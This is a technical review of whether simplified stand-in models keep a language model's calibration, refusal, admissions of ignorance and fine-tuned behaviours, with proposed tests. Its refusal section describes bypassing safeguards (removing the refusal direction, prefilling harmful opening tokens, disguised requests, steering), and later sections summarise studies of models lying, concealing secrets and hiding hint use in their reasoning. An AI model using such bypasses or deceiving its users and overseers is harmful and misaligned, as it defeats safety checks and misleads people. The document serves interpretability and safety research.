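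The LayerNorm-free model therefore still has the neurons, with the weights that normally identify them, but they no longer do anything. Someone who inspected only the weights would wrongly conclude that the stand-in regulates its confidence as the original does.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training (the further training that follows initial training on text). It concludes that these neurons can't explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. That may be true, but similar weights are weak evidence for it, because a neuron can keep its weights and lose its effect. Switching the neurons off in both models would be a better test.

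### Whether the neurons explain the overconfidence

Baroni and colleagues warn that the loss of confidence neurons is probably not the only cause of the overconfidence, and their figures support this. Removing LayerNorm lowered GPT-2 Medium's entropy by 0.33 nats, or about 12%, while disabling the top three confidence neurons in the original model lowered it by a little over 3%. Other confidence neurons may account for some of the difference, but the effect of these three is far too small to explain the full 12% drop.

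A test on GPT-2 Small supports the same conclusion. When the researchers disabled the top three neurons in the vanilla control, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free model, at about 2.785 nats. But the LayerNorm-free model's loss was still about 0.06 higher, so its confidence was less justified. Almost all of the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm remained unexplained.

Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention and MLP layers may also handle uncertainty less well when their inputs vary more in size. Another possible cause of the overconfidence is that the final vector grows during training without a final LayerNorm, which Kanavalau and colleagues call "logit chasing". In their small models, the penalty that holds σ near a fixed value strongly suppressed this growth. If logit chasing causes much of the overconfidence, LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models trained with that penalty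 should be better calibrated than those trained without it. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

The results for GPT-2 XL complicate the story further. Baroni and colleagues measured loss, entropy and ECE on the same 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. Subtracting entropy from loss gives the bin-free measure of overconfidence:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | ECE |
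|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Vanilla control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| LayerNorm removed | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

Removing LayerNorm accounts for all of the worsening in calibration as measured by ECE, but fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of it as measured by loss minus entropy. The measures can disagree because ECE uses only the top token, while entropy covers every token. Removing LayerNorm had a small effect on either measure compared with the control. The published entropy and ECE results for GPT-2 Medium compare the LayerNorm-free model only with the original, so fine-tuning may explain part of that change too.

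Confidence neurons also matter less in GPT-2 XL. The top three have about a tenth of the effect of those in GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues report that they increase the model's confidence instead of lowering it. (An appendix to the paper describes the reversal the other way round, but this seems to be a mix-up between confidence and entropy.) The result from GPT-2 Medium may therefore be a poor guide to larger models. The researchers' 2026 conference slides still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

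An ECE of 0.025 also doesn't reflect the few unusual texts on which the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL fails completely. The filtered test set excludes them, and including them would barely change the ECE, because one prediction among 500,000 can change it by at most about 0.000002.

### Rescaling with a temperature

The simplest way to correct an overconfident model is temperature scaling. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, in which zᵢ is the logit of token i:

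pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (sum over all tokens of exp(zⱼ/T))

A temperature T above 1 makes the token probabilities more even without changing their ranking. Researchers choose T on one set of text and check calibration on another. In a LayerNorm-free model, they can fold T into the output weights, so direct logit attribution stays exact.

Temperature scaling could well restore a LayerNorm-free model's average calibration. But because it divides the logits by the same number on every input, it can't restore the mechanism by which confidence neurons shrink them more on some inputs than on others.

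To see the difference, suppose the neuron in the worked example is active on half of all predictions and the original is perfectly calibrated. The stand-in has a fixed divisor, so its logit gap is always 2. A temperature of 1.29 lowers its confidence to the average accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Original's confidence | Stand-in's confidence | Stand-in's confidence at T = 1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 88% | 88% | 88% | 82.5% |
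| Neuron active | 77% | 77% | 88% | 82.5% |
| ECE over all predictions | | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |

The rescaled stand-in has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero because all its predictions fall into one bin, where its confidence equals the average accuracy. But it is underconfident by about 5.6 percentage points on half of the predictions and overconfident by the same amount on the other half. It no longer distinguishes the cases in which the original model lowers its confidence, and disabling the neuron would still have no effect.

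A rescaled stand-in is good enough for getting reasonable probabilities on average. But rescaling could make it worse for studying hedging, because it removes the most visible sign that the mechanism is missing.

The discussion of Heimersheim's post in which a reader asked about confidence regulation also includes a suggestion to fine-tune the LayerNorm-free model on the original's full token probabilities instead of on text alone. This would train it to be confident on the same inputs as the original. If this worked, the model would have to regulate its confidence without confidence neurons, which can't work when the final divisor is fixed.

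### Transcoders and linear attention

No one seems to have published calibration measurements for transcoder replacement models or for language models converted to linear attention, though there are reasons to expect errors in both.

A full replacement model keeps the final normalisation, so confidence neurons could in principle still have their effect. But a transcoder replaces their MLP layer and has to reproduce their output. In the worked example, suppose it writes only 3 of the neuron's 4 units. The vector's length is then √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, the logit gap is 1.41, and the top token's probability is 0.80 instead of 0.77. The top token doesn't change, so top-1 agreement wouldn't detect the error. Errors in other directions could raise or lower confidence, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

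Errors in earlier layers could matter too. Joshi and colleagues applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each layer of Phi-2, a small language model, as it answered multiple-choice questions in the humanities. Accuracy levelled off around layer 26, but ECE rose until about layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers. The last layers therefore seemed to correct the model's confidence after its answers were largely settled. The researchers found a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The model doesn't normally produce answers from its middle layers, so the figures for those layers are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that a stand-in could have the right answer by layer 26 but lose the later correction to its confidence.

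The closest evidence on linear attention comes from a small theoretical model. *In-context classification* (2026) compares a trained softmax-attention model with theoretical predictions for linear attention. The softmax model's logits varied noticeably less than predicted for linear attention in all four settings. Its loss was lower than predicted in some settings and higher in others. The study leaves differences in calibration and confidence to future work.

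Conversion methods also differ in how directly they train the final probabilities. During its layer-by-layer stage, *LoLCATs* (2024) passes the original model's outputs to the next layer, so this stage doesn't train the converted model to correct how its errors together affect its confidence. Methods that minimise KL divergence from the original, such as the one Raje and colleagues use, directly penalise confidence that differs from the original's, so they may produce better-calibrated models, at least on text like their training data.

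### How to test a stand-in's calibration

The missing experiments would not need new tools. For a transcoder replacement model, researchers should leave out the error terms. The test could then go as follows:

1. Run the original and the stand-in on the same new text, with a vanilla control if the stand-in needed fine-tuning. Use several hundred thousand tokens, and compute confidence intervals by resampling whole passages, since neighbouring tokens are related.
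2. Report ECE, the gap in each bin, and loss minus entropy.
3. Sort positions by the original's confidence, and compare the stand-in's average confidence and accuracy in each group. This shows whether the stand-in is unsure in the same places.
4. Repeat the measurements on passages that occur twice, where confidence neurons are known to be active. For linear attention, also vary the distance between the copies, because the running state may have lost the first one.
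5. Fit a temperature on half of the text and test it on the other half. If the ECE improves but the differences in step 3 remain, the stand-in has the right average confidence for the wrong inputs.
6. Hold the original's confidence neurons at their average activations and record how the entropy changes at each position. Then make the corresponding change in the stand-in. In a model with transcoders, this means subtracting the part of the final MLP output that lies in the directions the output matrix ignores, and replacing it with its average. Make this second change in the original too, so that the comparison is fair.

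## Checking refusal

A stand-in with slightly wrong probabilities can still be useful, but one that answers a request the original model refuses doesn't reproduce the decision a safety researcher wants to explain. Much of what safety training adds seems to be in the MLP layers, which transcoders replace. But researchers have hardly measured whether refusal survives simplification, and what seems to be the only direct test replaced a single layer.

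### How chat models refuse

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a preliminary study of the chat version of Google's Gemma-2-2B, divides refusal into three steps. The model computes a refusal signal from the prompt, the signal appears as a direction in the residual stream (the step researchers understand best), and later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, find the direction with a method that Arditi and colleagues used in 2024:

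r = (average vector on harmful requests) − (average vector on harmless requests)

After scaling r to length 1, they can remove it from any residual-stream vector h:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Removing the direction makes chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

A single direction may not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a small chat model's refusal direction into features for styles of wording, such as apology, hedging and official language. Only one of these features writes the opening token, which carries the causal effect. A stand-in could therefore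 reproduce most of the direction but lose the part that starts a refusal.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced the refusal signal to features for harmful requests, which feed features for refusal. Yeo and colleagues found the same order in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for the features behind refusals in seven categories of harm and treated those that appeared in every category (7 in Gemma, 10 in Llama) as refusal features. The features that varied by category seemed to represent the harmful content itself.

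To test the connection, they forced the harm features to negative values. The activation of the refusal features then fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random feature sets a hundred times as large reduced that activation by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

Rephrasing a harmful request to disguise it interferes with this chain. When Gemma complied with a rephrased request, its refusal features were 73% less active than on a plain version, compared with 18% less active when it still refused. The figures for Llama were 40% and 10%.

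Refusal features are most active at the end of the prompt, on the template tokens that introduce the assistant's answer. The first tokens of the answer also strongly affect whether the model refuses. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10% when they wrote the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer for the model. A stand-in that picks the wrong opening words could likewise continue from them, so an error in a few tokens may decide the whole answer.

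### Where refusal sits in the weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from models with safety training into partners of the same architecture without it, to see which weights transferred refusal. In their largest test, they chose 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained RealSafe-R1-7B refused and its partner answered. The partner refused 61 of them when given RealSafe's MLP weights, and 8 when given RealSafe's attention weights instead.

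Smaller tests on this pair and on a second pair, built on Llama-3.1-8B, gave the same ranking. The MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals in all six comparisons. The partner with RealSafe's MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, chosen by a similar filter, while the one with its attention weights refused 2.

The middle of the network seemed to matter most. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added them one block at a time, always choosing the block that increased refusals the most. They picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. Those layers alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100, so most of the effect came from combining blocks. The blocks' effects were not additive, since six of RealSafe's seven blocks produced 64 refusals and all seven produced 61.

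These results cover only two pairs of models, tested on requests chosen because the models in each pair disagreed about them. They show which weights can transfer refusal, but they are not direct evidence about transcoders. However, a full replacement model replaces every MLP layer, so it introduces errors in the layers whose weights accounted for most of the transfer in these experiments. Because the blocks interact, testing layers one at a time also can't reliably predict the effect of replacing them all.

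Simplifying attention could still weaken refusal. The researchers swapped one set of working softmax attention layers for another, so they did not test simplified attention. A linearised or sparsified layer might fail to carry information from the harmful words to the end of the prompt, leaving the MLP layers there with nothing to act on. At least 31 of the 100 requests also got past both mixed models, so refusing those probably requires safety-trained weights in both the attention and MLP layers.

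### Direct measurements

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replaced one middle MLP layer with a transcoder in each of three chat models and added no error term. They counted harmful answers to 1,073 requests from three collections that they had not used in training. Another language model judged the answers.

They also measured how strongly each model prefers to accept correction from its developers, and repeated the harmful requests while steering the models towards that preference. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to strengthen a behaviour. These are the results in per cent:

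| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, transcoder | Accepts correction, original | Accepts correction, transcoder | Harmful answers when steered, original | Harmful answers when steered, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4 | 10.9 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 | 16.3 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9 | 11.1 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 35.0 | 12.9 |

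Without steering, the rate of harmful answers changed by less than one percentage point in every model. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the other MLP layers still worked normally and could make up for some errors. Yu and colleagues had also trained the transcoders to match the original's token probabilities on harmful requests from a fourth collection, whereas most transcoders learn only to reproduce MLP outputs on general text. Similar overall rates also don't show that the original and the stand-in gave harmful answers to the same requests.

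The last two columns matter more to anyone who wants a stand-in. Steering made the original Gemma-3-4B give harmful answers almost four times as often, but it barely affected the version with the transcoder. Yu and colleagues wanted this result because they were trying to make steering safer. But someone who used their modified model to study why steering weakens refusal would find little weakening to explain, even though the two models behave almost identically without steering.

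No one seems to have published refusal rates for a model in which transcoders replace all the MLP layers. Studies of sparse autoencoders offer only indirect evidence. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that autoencoders trained on web text could not express the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model with a few interpretable features, and that training on chats helped.

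Yeo and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder trained on the base model, which has no chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, an error of about 31 degrees. Training the autoencoder further on chats raised the similarity to 0.98, or about 11 degrees. Yet on ordinary text, both autoencoders scored 99% on a standard measure of how much of the model's performance they preserve.

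The loss on harmful requests was misleading, because the first autoencoder lowered it despite being the poorer copy. The loss was 5.65 in the original model, 5.37 with the first autoencoder in place and 5.63 with the chat-trained one. Yeo and colleagues give no refusal rate for the reconstructed activations alone, so it's unclear how much an error of 31 degrees matters.

No one seems to have tested whether refusal survives LayerNorm removal, since the models that Baroni and colleagues produced are all versions of GPT-2. Conversions to linear attention haven't provided a test either. Bao started from a model without chat training and taught it a persona only after the conversion. The unstable refusals in the finished model may come from the conversion, the later training or the model's small size, and nobody can tell which without a refusal rate from before the conversion.

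Evidence that a stand-in still represents harm does not show that it still refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Codestral-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter coding model designed from the start to read text with a running state instead of attention. A simple classifier perfectly separated harmful from harmless requests using the activations of the model's best layer. But the model had little safety training and rarely refused, and amplifying its refusal direction produced garbled text before it produced a refusal.

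Research on fine-tuning and pruning also provides indirect evidence. Zong and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning unintentionally weakened refusal, and a pruning study that traced safety to about 3% of a model's parameters. These results suggest that refusal breaks more easily than general ability. They don't show what happens when a transcoder or a linear attention layer replaces part of a model, because none of the experiments tested that. The fine-tuning result applies most directly to stand-ins that need retraining, such as models without LayerNorm.

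### A refusal made of error nodes

The disguised request mentioned earlier is the clearest sign that transcoders can miss important parts of a model's computation. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could show that something at those positions contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal, but not how Haiku had decoded the words.

The local replacement model also refused, because Ameisen and colleagues had used error terms to add back everything the transcoder missed. If they had run the full replacement model instead, it would have lacked the information in those terms. The graph can't show whether the full model would have answered the request or still refused based on the remaining features.

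Transcoders probably fit such inputs worst because of how training uses a limited supply of features. Suppose a feature would reduce the squared error by δ whenever it is active, and that it is active on a share p of tokens. It then lowers the average error by

p · δ

A feature that reduces the error by 10 units on one token in a million lowers the average error by 0.00001. A feature that reduces it by 0.1 units on one token in a thousand lowers the average by 0.0001, ten times as much. Training will therefore tend to produce features for the common case, even though the error in the rare case is a hundred times as large.

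Disguised requests also use strange wording to avoid resembling ordinary harmful requests, so features that respond to familiar harmful words may stay below their thresholds. The original model's MLP layers don't face the same limit on how many units can be active, so they may combine many weak clues that a sparse transcoder drops. This is a plausible explanation of a single published case, and nobody seems to have measured how error nodes grow as requests become more disguised.

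The transcoder's training data also matters. The Qwen result suggests that web text contains too little of what makes a chat model refuse. Adding chats and harmful requests should help with familiar kinds of request, but the data can't include the new ways people keep finding to disguise harmful ones.

### Why error terms hide losses

Many studies of refusal add back the part of an activation that their features miss. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They placed an autoencoder after the sixth layer and fixed one refusal-related feature at a high value.

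Let x be the original activation and x̂ the autoencoder's reconstruction. The feature has activation a and decoder vector d, and the researchers change a to c. With the error term x − x̂ included, the next layer receives

x̂ + (c − a)d + (x − x̂) = x + (c − a)d

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving only the original activation plus a multiple of one vector, so the result doesn't depend on how well the other features capture refusal. If c equals a, the next layer receives exactly x, so the match is guaranteed, as in a local replacement model.

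With c set to 12, Phi-3 Mini refused 96% of unsafe requests in one collection, up from 58%. It also refused 68% of safe ones, up from 6%. The experiment shows that the chosen feature can cause refusals. O'Brien and colleagues used the original model with no autoencoder as their baseline, so they couldn't tell whether the sparse features alone would have preserved the refusals Phi-3 Mini already made, though their purpose didn't require this.

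Testing whether refusal survives would take one more run, in which the next layer receives only the reconstruction x̂, without any steering. The same applies to transcoders. Researchers can also locate the loss by restoring the error terms at only some positions. If refusal disappears without the error terms and returns when they are restored on the disguised words, the features are missing something at those words that the refusal depends on.

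### A test for refusal

The prompts should come in three groups. Plainly harmful requests test whether the stand-in still makes ordinary refusals. Harmless requests with similar wording test whether it refuses too much. O'Brien and colleagues give the example "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Disguised requests test the stand-in where the error-node case suggests that transcoders are weakest.

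Pairing each disguised request with a plain version helps. Yeo and colleagues made such pairs by asking another language model to rewrite the disguised requests. If the stand-in matches the original only on the plain version, it has probably lost the ability to recognise disguised requests. Each group should include requests that the original refuses and requests that it answers. Testing only the requests it refuses would reveal refusals that the stand-in has lost, but not ones that it has added.

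The original model and the stand-in should both write full answers. The first token is convenient to measure, but it doesn't reliably show refusal, because a model can apologise and then comply, or begin to answer and then stop. When Yeo and colleagues ranked features only by their effect on the first token, Gemma's top features often related to creativity or programming syntax rather than refusal.

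Automatic grading needs care because a poor stand-in may write nonsense, which graders can mistake for a harmful answer. Yeo and colleagues found that searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot help you" counted meaningless repetition as a successful attack because the phrases were missing. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, also classified some meaningless or irrelevant answers as harmful. Graders should therefore have separate categories for refusals, harmful answers, safe answers that don't refuse, and incoherent text. Zong and colleagues read every answer themselves, which is feasible for a few hundred prompts.

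The comparison should then go prompt by prompt. Suppose an original model refuses 270 of 300 harmful requests. Here are invented results for a stand-in that needed fine-tuning and for a control with the same fine-tuning but no simplification:

| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals added | Total refusals | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | 4 | 268 | 10 |
| Stand-in | 15 | 13 | 268 | 28 |

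In the paired results, the stand-in changed 28 decisions, nearly three times as many as the control, which suggests that fine-tuning explains only about 10 of them. Refusal rates alone would hide this difference and make the two models look equally close to the original. If the models choose tokens at random, the baseline is again how often the original agrees with itself across repeated runs.

Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. By the rule that n matching prompts still allow a true rate of about 3/n, no changed decision in 300 independent prompts allows a rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no change is

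0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A stand-in used to study a thousand requests could therefore still get ten of them wrong.

A cleverer analysis of the same yes-or-no results would not help much. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove that establishing a claim with an error probability of at most α takes, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D

trials. D is the information that one trial gives, on average, for telling the truth apart from the closest case in which the claim would be false. Here the claim is that fewer than 1% of decisions differ. If in truth none do, D is −log(0.99), or about 0.01, and with α = 0.05 the formula gives 298 prompts. Claims that are further from being false take fewer trials. The same study also used its method to establish claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters.

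Each group needs 300 prompts of its own. If a group had only 100 and none of the decisions changed, the true rate of change could still be about 3%. Rewordings of the same request shouldn't count as independent prompts. Yu and colleagues sorted their 1,073 requests by intent and found only 481 distinct clusters. If a stand-in changed no decisions on that collection, the 95% upper limit on its rate of changed decisions would be about 0.3% counting every request separately, but about 0.6% counting each cluster once.

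## Checking admission of ignorance, deception and behaviours learned in fine-tuning

Chat models also decline questions when they don't know the answer. A stand-in that loses this behaviour will make up facts where the original would admit ignorance. Researchers have traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This mechanism works by suppression, which attribution graphs are bad at showing.

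### The "can't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it guessed pickleball. When they asked about the same obscure name in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

The attribution graph traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active across chat prompts switch this group on, so declining seems to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". The Jordan features activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group.

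Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The circuit also explains why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Recognising the name had apparently switched off its default of declining, although Haiku lacked the answer.

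Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A feature missing from the graph

Attribution graphs normally include only active features. A graph for "Basketball" can therefore show how "Jordan" led to the name of a sport, but not why Haiku answered at all. These invented numbers show what gets lost, for a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1:

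| Input to the feature | Batkin question | Jordan question |
|---|---|---|
| From chat features | +3 | +3 |
| From unfamiliar-name features | +2 | 0 |
| From known-entity features | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 5 | −1 |
| Activation | 5 | 0 |

On the Jordan question, the feature's activation is zero, so it contributes nothing to later features or to the output. The graph therefore leaves out both the feature and the −4 that turned it off.

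Researchers can find the missing feature by comparing the two questions. They note which features are active for the unknown name, add them by hand to the graph for the known name, and trace their inputs. The −4 from the known-entity features now appears. This works only if they already suspect that familiarity matters, because tens of millions of other features are also inactive. In a less guided search, they would switch off active features one at a time and see which inactive ones turn on.

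A stand-in needs to be tested on both questions too. If it had lost the "can't answer" features, it would still answer the Jordan question correctly, and only the Batkin question would reveal the loss. A stand-in that kept those features but lost the mechanism that suppresses them would decline both questions. Nobody seems to have run such pairs through a full replacement model.

Freezing attention may hide another part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find one feature in Gemma 2 that is active on known names and another that is active on unknown ones, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma 2 chat model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a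 name to the end of the prompt, an effect that an attribution graph can't show.

Haiku's default isn't universal either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* examined 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B failed to answer correctly. Qwen declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended, and answered the other 402 wrongly. A search through 32,768 autoencoder features found several linked to declining but none that marked made-up answers in general. Qwen therefore seems to attempt an answer by default, though the autoencoder captured only half of the variance and could have missed a relevant feature. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it couldn't answer.

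As with refusals of harmful requests, the opening words can mislead about whether the model goes on to decline. In the same study, pushing Qwen's activations towards declining made 97% of its previously wrong answers start like an admission of ignorance, but only 30% turned out to be one. In most of the others, Qwen began with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then made a claim anyway.

### Features linked to deception

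*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) defines deception as withholding available information because of an explicit instruction. In 100 prompts, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a random key such as "xhf2l1jk", told it to keep the key hidden, and then asked for it. They counted an answer as deceptive unless it revealed the key. Many people would call this confidentiality, since a model that openly declines to share a secret doesn't mislead anyone.

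The researchers used public per-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. Starting from words such as "private" and "hidden", they followed the arrows to features for secrecy, negation and concealment, and kept those that flipped an answer when steered. This gave 112 features. They then steered the ten that occurred most often:

| Steering | Deceptive answers that became non-deceptive | Non-deceptive answers that became deceptive |
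|---|---|---|
| Negative | 100% | 0% |
| Positive | 50% | 21% |

Negative steering worked every time. Positive steering should have increased deception, but it made Qwen reveal the key in half of the cases where Qwen had withheld it. According to the paper's formula, steering raised each activation to six times its normal value or lowered it to minus four times that value. Steering this strong may have disrupted the model in other ways too.

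Two of the ten features, one for confidentiality and one for obscuring information, had the most outgoing connections. Steering this pair negatively flipped 100% of deceptive answers, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs drawn from the other eight. But all ten features were selected partly because steering them had flipped answers. The comparison therefore shows that some of the selected features matter more than others, but not how often equally strong steering of arbitrary features would make Qwen reveal the key.

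Another problem is that the prompts contain words such as "hidden", so secrecy features would probably be active whether or not Qwen withheld the key. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, studied lies that models told without being asked to. They put 38 models into a party game in which a player with a secret role does better by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. In Gemma 2, autoencoder features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies, and only one feature, for secrecy, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering more than 100 features related to deception failed to stop the lies, though steering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

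DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in a second test, on insider trading. The features' average activations differed clearly between prompts on which Llama made the illegal trade and prompts on which it refused. But the features that differed most related to subjects such as securities regulation and trade-execution code. Those differences may reflect variation in the wording of the 149 prompts as much as any decision to deceive.

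### Does the stand-in itself deceive?

None of these experiments tests whether a stand-in deceives when the original does. Lim and colleagues report graphs and steering results, but they don't report a run in which the transcoders replaced the MLP layers without error terms. A transcoder could have a good secrecy feature and still fail to pass that feature's effect on to the answer.

Their prompts would suit such a test if researchers added a second version of each one, with the same key but no instruction to hide it. Here are invented results, as the percentage of answers that don't contain the key:

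| Model | Told to hide the key | Free to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 1 |
| Stand-in that still withholds | 78 | 3 |
| Stand-in that ignores the instruction | 4 | 3 |
| Stand-in that can't copy the key | 100 | 100 |

Without the second column, the last stand-in would look like the most deceptive model. A stand-in can easily lose the ability to copy a random string, since one wrong character makes the copy wrong. Because only a false key is a lie, graders should also count false keys separately from open refusals.

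### Transcoders trained before fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune models often, and training new transcoders each time is expensive, so researchers sometimes apply a base model's transcoders to a fine-tuned descendant. Suppose TC is a transcoder for the base model, and x is an input to the same layer in the fine-tuned model. Its error splits into two parts:

MLP_new(x) − TC(x) = [MLP_base(x) − TC(x)] + [MLP_new(x) − MLP_base(x)]

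The first bracket is the transcoder's usual error, perhaps larger than normal because fine-tuning has also changed x. The second is what fine-tuning changed in the layer itself. Even a perfect copy of the base layer would leave the whole second bracket unexplained. In a local replacement model, the second bracket goes into the error nodes, so the graph may not explain the change that a researcher wants to understand.

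*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* avoids this by training a transcoder on the change alone. The original is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which developers made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by fine-tuning it on long chains of reasoning. The stand-in keeps the reasoning model's attention layers but uses the base model's MLP layers, each with a small transcoder T beside it:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

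The researchers compared next-token predictions on 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model. Top-1 error is 100% minus the top-1 agreement with that model:

| Model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: reasoning model with the base MLP layers | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
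| Hybrid with fully retrained MLP layers | 8.5% |

KL divergence followed the same pattern. The last row is a practical limit, because the researchers had different training text from the reasoning model's developers. The best adapters came within 0.7 percentage points of that limit with at most ten active features per layer on average, whereas ordinary transcoders typically use 20 to 200.

The researchers also had the models write full solutions to mathematics and science problems. With adapters, the stand-in's answers were as long as the reasoning model's, from about 4,000 tokens on one test to 13,000 on another, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning. The hybrid without adapters had the same top token as the reasoning model 71.5% of the time, but showed little sign of reasoning when it generated its own text.

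Reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking a step. The researchers traced this habit to 5,623 of the 229,000 adapter features. Most of these directly promote hesitation words, and the rest respond to the prompt's formatting. Removing both groups lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved answer length. Adding both groups to the hybrid, which almost never wrote "wait", raised the frequency to 8.2. Changing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

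In one solution, the model reached the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the "70" and no adapter features for checking the result, which suggests that the model wrote "Wait" out of habit rather than doubt. But these graphs leave the base model's computation unexplained by design, so they would not show any checking that the base model already did.

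Adapters also don't explain changes to attention. In the hybrid, those changes alone didn't produce reasoning, but they could matter more for another behaviour. "Wait" is common in the reasoning transcripts the researchers used to train the adapters, so these results don't show that adapters would capture a rare fine-tuned behaviour.

### Reconstruction errors as an alarm

A base model's transcoders may still show where fine-tuning changed the model, because their errors should grow there. Singhal and Kumar tested this in *Believe it or Not* on a version of Gemma 3 1B they had trained to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one, but its written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

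Singhal and Kumar applied public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), trained on the unmodified model, to the fine-tuned model. The errors pointed to new computation in layers 20 to 23, and two features were active on every test prompt but never in the original model. The pattern of extra errors was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (correlation 0.971). They take this as proof that the model had learned to conceal hints whatever their content.

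Another of their results weakens that conclusion. The part of the signal specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change from training, and the CLTs couldn't tell it apart from harmless changes in format. If both sets of errors share a component ten times as large as the part that differs, their correlation will be about

10² / (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.99

even if the shared component is nothing but formatting. The alarm detects that training changed the model, which the researchers already knew. To learn whether it detects concealment, they would need a control with the same training and answer format that openly mentions its hints.

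### Why stand-ins might lose these behaviours, and some counterexamples

The behaviours in this section are hard to capture with a stand-in fitted to ordinary text. Chat-style admissions of ignorance and strategic lies are rare in such text and depend on particular conditions. "Can't answer" features matter partly when they are inactive, and fine-tuning can add behaviours that the base model never had. As with disguised requests, training does little to make a transcoder reproduce these behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues found, for example, that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. The CLT in which they found Haiku's "can't answer" circuit had also been fitted to fine-tuning data.

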